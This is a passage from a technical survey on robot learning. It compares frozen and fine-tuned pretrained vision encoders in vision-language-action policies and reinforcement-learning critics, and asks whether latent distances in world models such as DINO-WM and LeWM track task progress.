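| Actions as digits | 50.3% |
| Co-training | 51.1% |
| One encoder frozen, actions as digits | 69.0% |
| Actions as digits, co-training | 78.2% |
| All three | 78.5% |

Freezing one encoder added 20.5 points on its own but only 0.3 once the other two changes were in place. Co-training may protect much of the same information, in which case the frozen encoder would add less. Huang and colleagues had also found that freezing one of two encoders helped a weak policy.

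The frozen encoder was more useful in some unfamiliar conditions. With the other two changes in place, it raised success from 73.1% to 76.6% when lighting, textures, distractors and camera positions varied. With the background masked out, it made almost no difference (76.2% against 76.4%). On reworded instructions, the frozen encoder raised success from 62.5% to 84.5% for picking up a can but lowered it from 82.1% to 78.2% for moving one object near another.

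These comparisons all use OpenVLA, which has two different encoders, and they test freezing one of them. Grover and colleagues tested the duplicated encoder only in π0, and only together with digit actions and co-training, so how much the duplicate contributed is unknown. The combination raised success from 62.6% to 69.2% in familiar scenes, and from 9% to 30% on average over 12 real-robot tests.

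### Which limits preserve distances between images

| Method | What it holds fixed or near fixed | Cost in training | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alignment | Projected patch features at one layer, through a penalty | Small, since a program can compute the teacher's features in advance | None |
| FiberTune | The same kind of features, except the action directions and the average over patches | About 9% more time per step and around 1 GB of memory | None |
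| Partly frozen dual encoder | One encoder's entire output, exactly | Vision-language data in half of every batch, in the full method | 0.8 to 1.0 seconds more per action, including the time to write digits |

With either penalty, the fine-tuned encoder's features can still change when the action loss outweighs it, while the frozen encoder's output is fixed. OpenVLA had two encoders from the start, so its extra delay presumably comes from writing out digits. π0 also has to run a second encoder.

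A goal-distance reward needs the distances between embeddings to stay the same, and plain alignment doesn't ensure this. Even a perfect match would only give the projected features the teacher's arrangement. The distances between features before projection could still change, because different features can have the same projection. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the projected vectors.

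An imperfect match loosens the limit further. For vectors $u$ and $z$ of length one, $\|u-z\|^2 = 2-2\cos(u,z)$. If the policy's vector for a patch has a cosine of 0.95 with the teacher's in both the current image and the goal image, each vector is about 0.32 from the teacher's, so the distance between the two images at that patch can be wrong by up to 0.63. A pair 0.2 apart for the teacher could be anywhere from 0 to 0.83 apart for the policy. That error could make progress hard to detect in the last steps of a task, when the current image already looks much like the goal.

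FiberTune constrains these distances even less. Centring removes the average over patches, so two images' average embeddings can move apart without changing the alignment loss. The filter exempts the features that predict the action, which probably include some that track progress, such as the gap between gripper and object. The rank term spreads out the remaining features. *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests penalties on the inner products between patches, but these products describe relations within a scene, not its distance from a goal.

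Dalal and colleagues' penalty comes closer because it compares the features directly with their original values. If it keeps two images' features within $\delta$ of those values, the distance between the two images' features can change by at most $2\delta$. But the penalty doesn't guarantee any particular $\delta$, and their published measurements of how well the features kept their geometry cover only text tokens.

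The dual encoder preserves distances exactly, but only in its frozen part. The squared distance to a goal image $o_g$ splits into two terms:

$$\|z-z_g\|^2 = \|f_{\phi_0}(o)-f_{\phi_0}(o_g)\|^2 + \|f_{\phi}(o)-f_{\phi}(o_g)\|^2 .$$

The second term changes as the encoder trains, but a builder could keep the reward fixed by computing it from the first term alone. Switching adapters off also keeps the reward fixed but needs an extra pass, which this approach avoids because the policy already runs the frozen encoder.

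## Pretrained encoders under reinforcement learning

Nearly all the policies compared so far learned by imitation, where the target for each image is a recorded action that never changes. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms instead train a critic, a network $Q(o,a)$ that estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the robot takes action $a$ on seeing image $o$. The policy, here called the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. If a step earns reward $r$ and leads to image $o'$, the critic's target is

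$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{target}}(o',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the next action and $Q_{\text{target}}$ is the critic itself or a slowly updated copy of it. This is called bootstrapping, because the network's own estimate stands in for rewards the robot hasn't yet collected.

The target therefore moves whenever the critic changes. The images change too, because a better policy takes the robot to different places. Early in training, there may be almost no reward. If every reward so far is zero, a critic that outputs zero everywhere matches its target exactly, even if the encoder gives every image the same embedding. Behaviour cloning penalises such an encoder from the start.

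*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found signs of this in Atari games. The rank of the features fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one agent started to learn only after its features had recovered from a collapse.

### How moving targets affect features

Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, analysed a critic that is linear in its embedding, $Q = w^\top z$. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ and $b_t = \mathbb{E}[z\,y_t]$. The best weights at time $t$ are $w_t^* = \Sigma^{-1}b_t$, and they move as the targets do. If $\Sigma$ stays constant and training takes very small steps, the error $e = w - w_t^*$ follows

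$$\dot e = -2\,\Sigma\, e - \Sigma^{-1}\dot b_t .$$

The first term shrinks the error, and the second adds to it as the targets drift. In a direction where the embedding has variance $\lambda$ around zero, steady drift makes the critic lag by $|\dot b|/(2\lambda^2)$. With a hundredth of the variance, the lag is 10,000 times as large for the same drift in $b_t$. In practice, $b_t$ usually moves more slowly in low-variance directions, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. A critic can therefore have trouble using a feature that varies very little in the embedding.

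To prevent weak directions, Saheb Pasand and colleagues added a penalty called SIGReg, which projects the embeddings onto random directions and pushes the values along each one towards the same bell curve. They first tested it without reinforcement learning, by repeatedly shuffling the labels in an image-classification dataset. Under ordinary training, the embeddings lost rank and more neurons became inactive, so changing targets alone can cause collapse. The same happened in Atari with PQN, an algorithm that learns by bootstrapping. SIGReg kept the rank high and improved learning in 51 of 57 games, with a median gain of 138% in the area under the learning curve. The gains were smaller with PPO, which they suggest is less affected by shifting data and targets.

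These agents' encoders weren't pretrained, so the experiments don't measure how quickly reinforcement learning damages good features. A frozen encoder also doesn't fully satisfy the theory's assumption about $\Sigma$, because the robot still sees different images as its policy changes.

### A slow encoder on Atari

An older experiment started from pretrained encoders. Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SGI, which pretrains an encoder on recorded play of a game without using its rewards. The encoder learns from three tasks: predicting later embeddings, working out which action connects two successive states, and estimating how to reach a chosen state. The agent then gets 100,000 steps in the game, about two hours of play. Its score is

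$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}},$$

so 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human. These are the results over 26 games, with ten training runs for each:

| Encoder during reinforcement learning | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, trained | 0.343 | 0.565 | 3 |
| Pretrained, trained freely | 0.429 | 0.845 | 8 |
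| Pretrained, frozen | 0.499 | 0.971 | 8 |
| Pretrained, trained at a much lower rate | 0.679 | 1.149 | 9 |

The lower learning rate was about 100 times smaller than the normal one, whereas a tenfold reduction is common in robot policies. The best result came from small updates, as it did when *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* adapted an encoder from demonstrations.

Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that gradients early in fine-tuning disrupt the pretrained features. An untrained head can also distort features in imitation learning, but the problem may last longer in reinforcement learning. The critic first learns the values of a poor policy, and features fitted to those values may be less useful than the pretrained ones for predicting the values of a better policy.

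Freezing had an advantage in this test because each encoder had trained on images from the same game. During fine-tuning, the low learning rate and continued training on predicting later embeddings both protected the encoder. Without the prediction task, the median fell from 0.679 to 0.452.

Pretraining itself could also cause collapse, in which different states come to have similar embeddings. This happened when Schwarzer and colleagues pretrained only on predicting later embeddings, and the median score was 0.009, far below the score without pretraining. Adding the task of identifying the agent's action raised the median to 0.629. The action can't be identified from a constant embedding, so this task trains the encoder to keep states apart.

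### Information that is present but hard to use

A policy can fail even when its frozen encoder encodes all the information the task needs. *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (Arnold and Sha, 2023) showed this with a simple game in which a block moves right across the screen and has to jump over an obstacle. The best policy is to jump when the block is exactly 14 pixels to the left of the obstacle and to move right otherwise.

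They made 140 versions by moving the obstacle, trained an agent on half with PPO, and transferred its encoder to the other half. With the encoder frozen, the new policy did much worse than one trained from scratch. With fine-tuning, it learned well. Arnold and Sha then tested what each encoder represented:

| Test on the new versions | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in distance to the obstacle, linear probe | 0.94 | 0.79 |
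| Best action identified by a linear probe | 100% | 100% |
| Five nearest neighbours that call for the same action | 91.41% | 98.75% |

A linear probe on the frozen features always predicted the right action, so a linear policy head that plays perfectly must exist, but reinforcement learning failed to find it. The probe was trained on a fixed dataset with the right action labelled for every image, whereas PPO had to learn the right actions from rewards while its own changing behaviour altered the data.

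The nearest-neighbour test suggests that the search was hard because images that call for different actions have similar embeddings. An update that makes jumping more likely in one image would then also make it more likely in the others. The seven-point difference may also understate the problem. Most frames call for moving right, which is probably why even a random network scored 82.98%, so the errors could be concentrated around the few frames that matter. The frozen features were also less robust than the fine-tuned ones, with the probe's accuracy falling faster when the researchers rotated the images by a few degrees.

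A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is safe to freeze for reinforcement learning. It shows that the encoder's features contain the probed information, but not how easily a policy can learn to use it from rewards. Chen and colleagues' probe of CoRP also predicted success poorly.

Arnold and Sha used a different probe to decide which layers to freeze:

1. Fine-tune the whole encoder on the new task, then record 10,000 state-action pairs from the resulting policy and estimate the value of each action.
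2. At each layer, reduce the features to 50 numbers and fit a linear model that predicts those values. Do this for both the original encoder and the fine-tuned one.
3. Starting from the input, freeze the layers where the original encoder predicts about as well as the fine-tuned one. Train the rest.

In the jumping game, this rule froze all the convolutional layers and left only the final linear layer to train. For a simulated walker, it froze the first two of four convolutional layers, and freezing only the first slowed learning. The largest gains came in Habitat, with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning had brought no clear benefit there. The best learning rate in the search was $10^{-6}$, the smallest tested, so the encoder barely changed. With partial freezing, the agent learned faster and ended with a higher score. However, the rule requires a complete fine-tuning run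 to determine which layers to freeze, and a real robot may not have time for one.

Arnold and Sha improved the results further by adding a loss that makes the policy choose similar actions for two altered copies of an image. This loss worked better than one that makes the copies' embeddings similar. They suggest that matching embeddings also pulls together images that merely look alike, such as one with the block 14 pixels from the obstacle and another with it 15 pixels away.

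### When frozen features make values diverge

Freezing the encoder can also make the critic unstable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023) pretrained encoders on recordings without actions or rewards, then trained agents on a fixed set of recorded experience. In early experiments, freezing the encoder often made the critic's value estimates diverge. They published no scores for the frozen versions and didn't investigate the cause.

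A standard kind of example shows how it can happen. Suppose a critic has one weight $w$, and the frozen feature is 1 for one image and 2 for the next. Its value estimates are then $w$ and $2w$. Every reward is zero, so both values should be zero, but the dataset contains only the step from the first image to the second. Each update gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\gamma\cdot 2w - w).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$, every update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, so after 50 updates it is more than 100 times its starting value. The critic's target grows along with its estimates. New experience from the second image would correct the mistake, but a fixed dataset can't provide it. If the first image's feature could train while the second stayed the same, it would grow until the first image's predicted value matched its target. The values would then stop growing but would still be wrong.

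Ghosh and colleagues therefore let the encoder train, but kept the pretraining loss as a restraint:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{pretrain}} .$$

The paper's own method used $\alpha=100$ on maze tasks and 10 elsewhere. Freezing had beaten free fine-tuning in SGI, but it failed in the jumping game and made values diverge in the paper's experiments, so neither freezing nor free fine-tuning is a safe default for reinforcement learning.

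### Partial fine-tuning under severe visual change

Jones and colleagues tested the options in DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined futures. Schneider and colleagues had found that frozen pretrained encoders improved neither learning speed nor generalisation in such systems. Jones and colleagues suspected that the changes in that study's test scenes were too mild to reveal a benefit, because the agents had trained on the same types of change.

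One study replaced DreamerV3's convolutional encoder with DINOv2 or CLIP and left the rest of the system unchanged. Each pretrained encoder was frozen, fine-tuned only in the last quarter of its layers, or fully fine-tuned. In one task, a simulated arm had to pick up household objects using a wrist camera; in the other, a car had to drive along a busy motorway. The agents trained for a million steps on the first task and 400,000 on the second, with three runs per version.

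With new objects and positions on the same table, returns fell by only 4.7% on average, and the pretrained encoders did slightly worse than the one trained from scratch. The results changed when the table had a darker wood texture or the weather turned bad:

| Change at test time | Fall in return, trained from scratch | Smallest fall with a pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partly fine-tuned) |
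| Mildly bad weather and light | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Severe weather and darkness | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

A fall of more than 100% means the agent did worse than random actions. With the new texture, agents trained from scratch or with full fine-tuning tended to turn the camera away from the table. Full fine-tuning worked under mild weather changes but failed under severe ones.

Partial fine-tuning had the highest average return under the hardest change in three of the four combinations of encoder and task. In the fourth, DINOv2 in the driving task, the frozen version did best. Frozen CLIP drove much worse than every other version even in clear weather. CLIP supplied only a single summary of the image, while DINOv2 supplied features for every patch. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026), which trained manipulation policies with PPO, also found a frozen summary insufficient for precise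 work and used frozen patch features instead.

The loss of general features seems to matter. Across the versions, ImageNet accuracy after robot training had a correlation of 0.92 with return under severe weather and 0.86 with return on the new table. But these correlations come from a handful of versions and mostly reflect the difference between full fine-tuning and the rest. They don't explain why partial fine-tuning often beat freezing even though it caused more forgetting. Jones and colleagues suggest that the partly trained encoders lost some general knowledge but gained a better fit to the world model's objectives, including predicting rewards.

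Pretraining didn't speed up learning significantly. In the driving task, the from-scratch encoder's image-reconstruction loss leveled off within 25,000 steps, while learning the scene's dynamics took about 150,000 steps. If learning visual features wasn't the slow part, starting with better ones would save little time.

### RL Token: a small actor and critic on a fixed VLA

Training every weight of a vision-language-action model with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes freezing the vision-language backbone as common practice, and points out that this prevents the critic's gradient from improving the visual features the actor uses. The critic can then help the actor only by better estimating which actions were good.

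In April 2026, Physical Intelligence published a method that freezes the whole VLA during practice. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, started from π0.6 and collected one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task. They fine-tuned the VLA on these and, alongside it, trained a small transformer to compress the VLA's final-layer embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_M$ into a single vector, the RL token $z_{\text{rl}}$. A decoder has to rebuild the embeddings from that vector:

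$$L_{\text{ro}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left\| h\big(d([z_{\text{rl}},\bar z_1,\dots,\bar z_{i-1}])\big)_i - \bar z_i\right\|^2, \qquad \bar z_i = \mathrm{sg}(z_i).$$

The decoder $d$, with output layer $h$, predicts each embedding from the token and the embeddings before it. Any information missing from the earlier embeddings has to come from the token. The stop-gradient keeps the prediction loss from changing the VLA, which learns only from the demonstrated actions.

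Both the VLA and the compressor are then frozen, and the robot starts to practise. The critic and actor are new networks, with just two layers of 256 units for three of the four tasks. The actor receives the RL token, the robot's own state and the VLA's proposed actions $\tilde a$, and outputs the next ten actions. Its loss is

$$L_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2\right],$$

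where $x$ combines the token and the robot's state. The second term keeps the actor near the VLA's proposal, so it mostly makes local corrections. In half of the training examples, the method hides the proposal from the actor to stop it from simply copying. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure and can take over when needed.

Xu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the most precise part of each of these tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. This part lasts 5 to 20 seconds. After 15 minutes to five hours of robot data, the robot performed it up to three times as fast, and success with the screw rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, half of the attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had stopped probing around the port and instead pushed the connector in and wiggled it, which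 no demonstration showed.

The ablations, also on the Ethernet task, show how much depended on the embedding and how much on the rest of the method:

- Replacing the RL token with a frozen ResNet-10 pretrained on ImageNet halved the number of successes per ten minutes.
- Removing the penalty for leaving the VLA's proposal did the most harm.
- Hiding the proposal from the actor altogether slowed learning and caused more failures along the way, but the final performance was the same.
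- Choosing one action at a time gave a policy that couldn't reliably match the original VLA. This version also had to use the ResNet, because the VLA was too slow to run at every step.

Both encoders in the ResNet comparison were frozen, but only the VLA had first been trained on demonstrations of the task, so its advantage may come from that training as well as from its larger pretraining. Xu and colleagues kept the VLA frozen during practice in every version. Their results show that a frozen VLA can be enough for fast improvement, but not whether it is better than one that keeps learning.

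### Which layers and tokens to read

Reconstruction does not train the RL token to prioritise the details that matter for a particular task. In *eRLT* (October 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the choice of input matters by building RL tokens from different layers of a frozen VLA, or from different subsets of its final-layer tokens, for two LIBERO tasks. The best layer differed between the tasks and beat the final layer by 2.8 and 2.5 points of average success over training. The best subset also differed, and beat using all the final-layer tokens by 3.9 and 5.8 points.

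Their method learns what to read. It appends a trainable routing token to the VLA's input in a separate pass, so the VLA's proposed actions don't change. As the token passes through the frozen layers, it gathers information from the image and instruction. The method reads it at seven depths and takes a weighted average:

$$z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{7}\alpha_i\,u_t^{(i)} .$$

Here $u_t^{(i)}$ is the routing token's features at depth $i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are trainable and sum to one. The readout has 2,055 trainable parameters. It first learns to predict expert actions from demonstrations. During practice the critic's loss also updates it, but in simulation only once every 200 training steps. The target values come from a slowly changing copy, and the program stores raw images so that it can recompute the embeddings. These precautions limit the drift that a changing readout would cause.

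On seven simulated tasks, eRLT's success rate averaged over training was 0.626, compared with 0.506 for a token trained by reconstruction and 0.585 for a separate vision network that didn't use the VLA's features. The last result seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' ablation, in which replacing the RL token with a separate network greatly reduced performance. But the simulations used a different reinforcement-learning method. All the versions also eventually reached similar success rates in simulation, so the differences are mainly in learning speed.

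Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method on one task, moving a bowl to a plate:

| Readout | Success averaged over training |
|---|---|
| Full eRLT | 0.818 |
| Fixed during practice | 0.803 |
| Final layer only | 0.797 |
| No preparation on expert actions | 0.762 |
| Plain average over tokens | 0.742 |
| Reconstruction, as in RL Token | 0.707 |

Most of the gain over reconstruction remained when the readout stayed fixed during practice. Learning from expert actions beforehand mattered more than letting the critic adjust the readout later. The smallest differences may be noise, since the score varied between 0.749 and 0.823 with no clear pattern as the number of routing tokens increased from one to eight.

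The method also helped on a real arm, after 80 practice attempts at inserting a USB connector and 90 at inserting a ribbon cable. In the last ten USB attempts, eRLT succeeded nine times and the reconstruction token five times, while the VLA alone had succeeded in three out of ten. The reconstruction token often left the USB plug slightly off-centre, which blocked insertion. Both readouts reached ten out of ten with the ribbon cable, but eRLT did so sooner.

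A better readout can't recover detail that the frozen VLA never encoded. *Z-1* (2026) addresses this by training the backbone together with the action expert when failures point to perception, such as misjudging where an object is. Otherwise, it keeps the backbone frozen. Updating the VLA very slowly during practice worked best in SGI, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tried it.

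## Whether latent distance measures progress: frozen and end-to-end encoders compared

RL Token and eRLT both put trained layers between a frozen network's features and the robot's actions. A planner can instead score actions by latent distance alone, but then nothing downstream corrects for poorly arranged embeddings. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds such a planner on a frozen DINOv2 encoder.

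### Searching for actions that end near the goal

DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder to turn each image into 196 patch embeddings of 384 numbers each. It trains only a predictor, a transformer with about 19 million parameters, which learns to predict the next frame's patch embeddings from up to three recent frames and the robot's actions. The loss is squared error. Because the encoder that supplies the targets is frozen, the embeddings cannot collapse. The training data are recorded movements without rewards, many of them random.

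To plan, the system encodes the current image and a picture of the goal, then searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. Draw a batch of action sequences, for example 300, from a normal distribution.
2. Predict the final embedding $\hat z_T$ for each sequence and compute its cost, $\|\hat z_T - z_g\|_2^2$, where $z_g$ is the goal's embedding.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest costs and refit the distribution to them.
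4. After several rounds, carry out the first actions of the average remaining sequence, take a new image and plan again.

Zhou and colleagues compared several frozen encoders on 50 pairs of start and goal per task. In Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. These are success rates in per cent:

| Frozen features | Maze | Wall | Reacher | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, all patches | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
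| DINOv2, one summary vector | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| R3M | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet labels | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 |

The first two rows use the same network, so the patches must account for the difference. They could help by making the future easier to predict or by making the distance more informative, but the success rates don't distinguish between these explanations. The patches also make planning slow. A search with 100 sequences and ten rounds took 53 seconds.

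### Training the encoder with the predictor

In March 2026, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, presented a much smaller alternative, LeWM. Its encoder has about 5 million parameters, starts from random weights and outputs a single embedding of 192 numbers. The encoder and predictor train together without a stop-gradient, so prediction error alone would allow complete collapse. LeWM prevents this with SIGReg, the penalty that Saheb Pasand and colleagues applied to critics:

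$$L = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \beta = 0.1 .$$

SIGReg picks 1,024 random directions $u$ of length one. Along each, it projects the batch's $N$ embeddings to single numbers $h_n = u^\top z_n$ and measures how far these are from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$T(h) = \int w(t)\left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{ith_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt .$$

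The sum is the characteristic function of the projected values, which describes their whole distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of the standard normal distribution. The weight $w(t)$ sets how much each $t$ counts, and the penalty is the average of $T$ over all directions. If every embedding is the same, the sum has magnitude 1 at every $t$ while $e^{-t^2/2}$ shrinks towards zero, so a collapsed encoder receives a large penalty. If the projections match in every direction, the full distributions also match, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold. SIGReg therefore pushes the embeddings to spread equally in all 192 directions.

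PLDM, an earlier end-to-end method, uses seven loss terms. One is the prediction error, and four keep features varied and uncorrelated across the batch and over time. Another penalises large jumps between successive frames, and the last trains the model to identify the action that links two frames. Maes and colleagues searched 256 settings of the weights on Push-T and used the best one for every task. That setting gave zero weight to two terms, including the action-identification term, which had helped to prevent collapse in SGI. PLDM might do better if tuned for each task.

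The same group later compared the three models on a shared platform in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026). In Cube, a simulated arm must pick up and place a cube.

| World model | Encoder | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Trained from scratch | 94% | 72% |
| PLDM | Trained from scratch | 78% | 62% |
| DINO-WM | Frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 86% |

LeWM and DINO-WM perform about equally well on Push-T. In the original paper, LeWM scored 96% and DINO-WM 92%, with spreads of two to three points across training runs. LeWM did better on Reacher, while DINO-WM did better on Two-Room, another task with two rooms and a door.

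LeWM plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It is faster because it predicts one embedding instead of 196, not because its encoder is trained. With equal compute for planning, LeWM did better than DINO-WM on both Push-T and Cube.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the encoders also differ in size, pretraining and the form of their output. Fine-tuning DINOv2 jointly with a predictor is a closer test. DINOv2's general features might also help in unfamiliar scenes, but there is little evidence for this. In a harder Push-T test, changing the pusher's colour cut LeWM's success from 50.8% to 12.0% and DINO-WM's only from 20.0% to 18.0%. But DINO-WM's success was already low, and a new background colour cut it to 10.0%.

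Two-Room is the simplest of the tasks, which makes LeWM's weakness there puzzling. A linear probe recovered the agent's position from LeWM's embedding with a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.824 for DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues concluded that the embedding wasn't missing information and suggested that the predictor or the planning procedure caused the weakness. The latent distance itself could also be the cause.

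### Latent distance against distance in the task

In August 2026, Hu and colleagues measured how well latent distances match real ones. For each of five tasks, they took 1.12 million pairs of images the models hadn't trained on and ranked the pairs twice, by squared latent distance and by squared distance between the task states, such as the positions and angles of the arm and block. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

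| Task | DINO-WM (frozen encoder) | LeWM (trained end to end) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | .85 | .41 |
| Push-T | .70 | .13 |
| PointMaze | .50 | .52 |
| Reacher | .46 | .18 |
| Cube | .46 | .00 |

The frozen encoder's distances fit the task state much better on four of the five tasks. However, LeWM's embeddings do contain state information, since linear probes on Push-T recovered the state slightly better from them (an average $R^2$ of 0.92) than from DINO-WM's (0.87).

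To explain how a feature can be easy to decode and still have little effect on distance, Hu and colleagues define metric leverage, a direction's expected contribution to the squared distance between two random embeddings. Write each embedding in terms of perpendicular directions $u_j$, chosen so that its coordinates $c_j$ along them are uncorrelated:

$$z - \mu = \sum_j c_j u_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(c_j) = \lambda_j .$$

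Here $\mu$ is the average embedding, so each $c_j$ has mean zero. For a second, independently drawn embedding $z'$ with coordinates $c'_j$, the squared distance splits into one term per direction:

$$\|z-z'\|_2^2 = \sum_j (c_j-c'_j)^2 .$$

The difference $c_j-c'_j$ also has mean zero, so the expected value of its square is its variance. Because the two embeddings are independent, their variances add:

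$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c_j-c'_j)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(c_j-c'_j) = \mathrm{Var}(c_j)+\mathrm{Var}(c'_j) = 2\lambda_j .$$

A direction with variance $\lambda$ therefore contributes $2\lambda$ to the average cost. A feature with a hundredth of another's variance contributes a hundredth as much, however important it is to the task.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, $z = (b,\ 0.1p)$. The object's position $p$ decides whether the task succeeds, and the arm's resting position $b$ doesn't matter. Both are independent and have variance 1. A decoder can recover $p$ exactly by multiplying the second coordinate by ten. But the two coordinates contribute 2 and 0.02 to the expected squared distance, so the object accounts for only 1% of it. Now let the goal image have $b=0$ and $p=0$, and compare two plans:

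| Plan | Object's final position | Arm's final position | Latent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the object to the goal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Leaves the object far away | 3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The planner picks the plan that fails.

SIGReg may make this problem worse. If it worked perfectly, each of LeWM's 192 directions would contribute 1/192 of the expected squared distance. The six numbers that describe the state in Push-T would then account for about 3% of the total, unless the encoder spread them over more than six directions. The usual method of preventing collapse does not help make distances meaningful.

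### Training distances to match the task

Hu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, adds a term to LeWM's loss. At each training step it samples 4,096 pairs of images, half from the same short clip and half from different episodes. For pair $k$, let $x_k$ be the squared latent distance and $y_k$ the squared distance between the task states $q$, which the simulator supplies:

$$x_k = \|z_{i_k}-z_{j_k}\|_2^2,\quad y_k = \|q_{i_k}-q_{j_k}\|_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{corr}} = 1-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde x_k\,\tilde y_k .$$

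The tildes mean each list has been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the sum is the correlation between the lists. The loss is 0 if the correlation is perfect and 1 if there is none. SCALE needs the true state only during training, and it leaves the planner and its speed unchanged.

As a control, Hu and colleagues gave LeWM the same information in another way, by training a small head to predict the state from the embedding. If LeWM lacked only decodable information, this should help as much as SCALE. These are average success rates in per cent over five search sizes, from 30 to 9,000 candidate sequences per plan, using an improved version of CEM:

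| Task | LeWM | With SCALE | With state prediction | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 51.7 |
| Reacher | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Cube | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 62.5 |
| Two-Room | 82.5 | 92.7 | 83.3 | 98.2 |
| PointMaze | 80.9 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 90.4 |

SCALE beat plain LeWM on every task, by 2.5 to 10.2 points. With ordinary CEM, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 points. Each method had only two training runs, so the large gain on Two-Room is the most convincing, and the smallest gains could be noise.

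SCALE raised the rank correlation between latent and task distance to between .53 and .80, while state prediction left it close to LeWM's original values. State prediction still improved planning on some tasks, so better distances can't be the only way to get better plans. On Push-T it did as well as SCALE, even though its rank correlation was only .18. It also made the predictor more accurate there, which may explain this result.

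DINO-WM's results support the same conclusion. Its latent distances measured progress far better than LeWM's on Push-T and Reacher, but it succeeded less often, probably because its predictions were worse. Relative to the spread of its embeddings, its prediction error was eight times LeWM's on Push-T and three times LeWM's on Reacher. Hu and colleagues' version of DINO-WM may also have been weak. Even with the largest search and ordinary CEM, it reached only 74.8% success on Push-T, compared with 92% in Maes and colleagues' tests.

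On most tasks, SCALE also concentrated more of the embedding's variance in a few directions. This would appear as a move towards soft collapse on an effective-rank measure, but planning improved because those directions carried more information about the task.

One weakness is that Hu and colleagues measure true distance in a straight line, so two points on either side of a wall count as close even if the path around it is long. In a single training run on PointMaze, giving SCALE's loss a weight of 0.03 raised average success from 80.2% to 91.7%, but a weight of 1.0 lowered it to 75.2%. The larger weight may have hurt because it made the encoder fit straight-line distance too closely for a maze, but this is uncertain because larger weights kept helping on Two-Room, which also has a wall.

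### Frozen distances can mislead too

A rank correlation of .70 over random pairs doesn't guarantee that a planner can choose between similar plans. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested this by executing the action sequences that DINO-WM considered and comparing the real outcomes with the model's scores. They measured how much worse the top-scored sequence was than the best one available, on a scale where 0 is the best choice and 1 is a random pick.

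Among the final candidates of a small search, DINO-WM scored 0.59 on PointMaze and 0.57 on Push-T. When Zhang and Li removed prediction error by scoring the image each action sequence led to, the score fell to 0.08 on PointMaze but only to 0.51 on Push-T. The predictor caused most of the bad choices on PointMaze, whereas on Push-T the frozen encoder's latent distance couldn't separate good final candidates from bad ones.

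Planning can often succeed even when latent distance is a poor measure of progress. With a small search on PointMaze, the final candidates included a successful sequence in 88.9% of episodes, but the top-scored candidate succeeded in 56.9%. With a search of 30 rounds and 300 sequences per round, the top-scored candidate succeeded 72.9% of the time and a random final candidate 73.6%. Earlier rounds had already used the score to narrow the search to a good region, so the final choice made almost no difference. Planning again after each action raised success from 75.0% to 85.4%. Success rates such as those for LeWM and DINO-WM on Push-T are therefore weak evidence of which encoder's latent distances better measure progress.

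Latent distance can also level off far from the goal. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) finds this for both LeWM and DINO-WM by comparing latent distance with the length of the real path to the goal. A planner that starts far away then gets nearly the same score for states at quite different distances from the goal.

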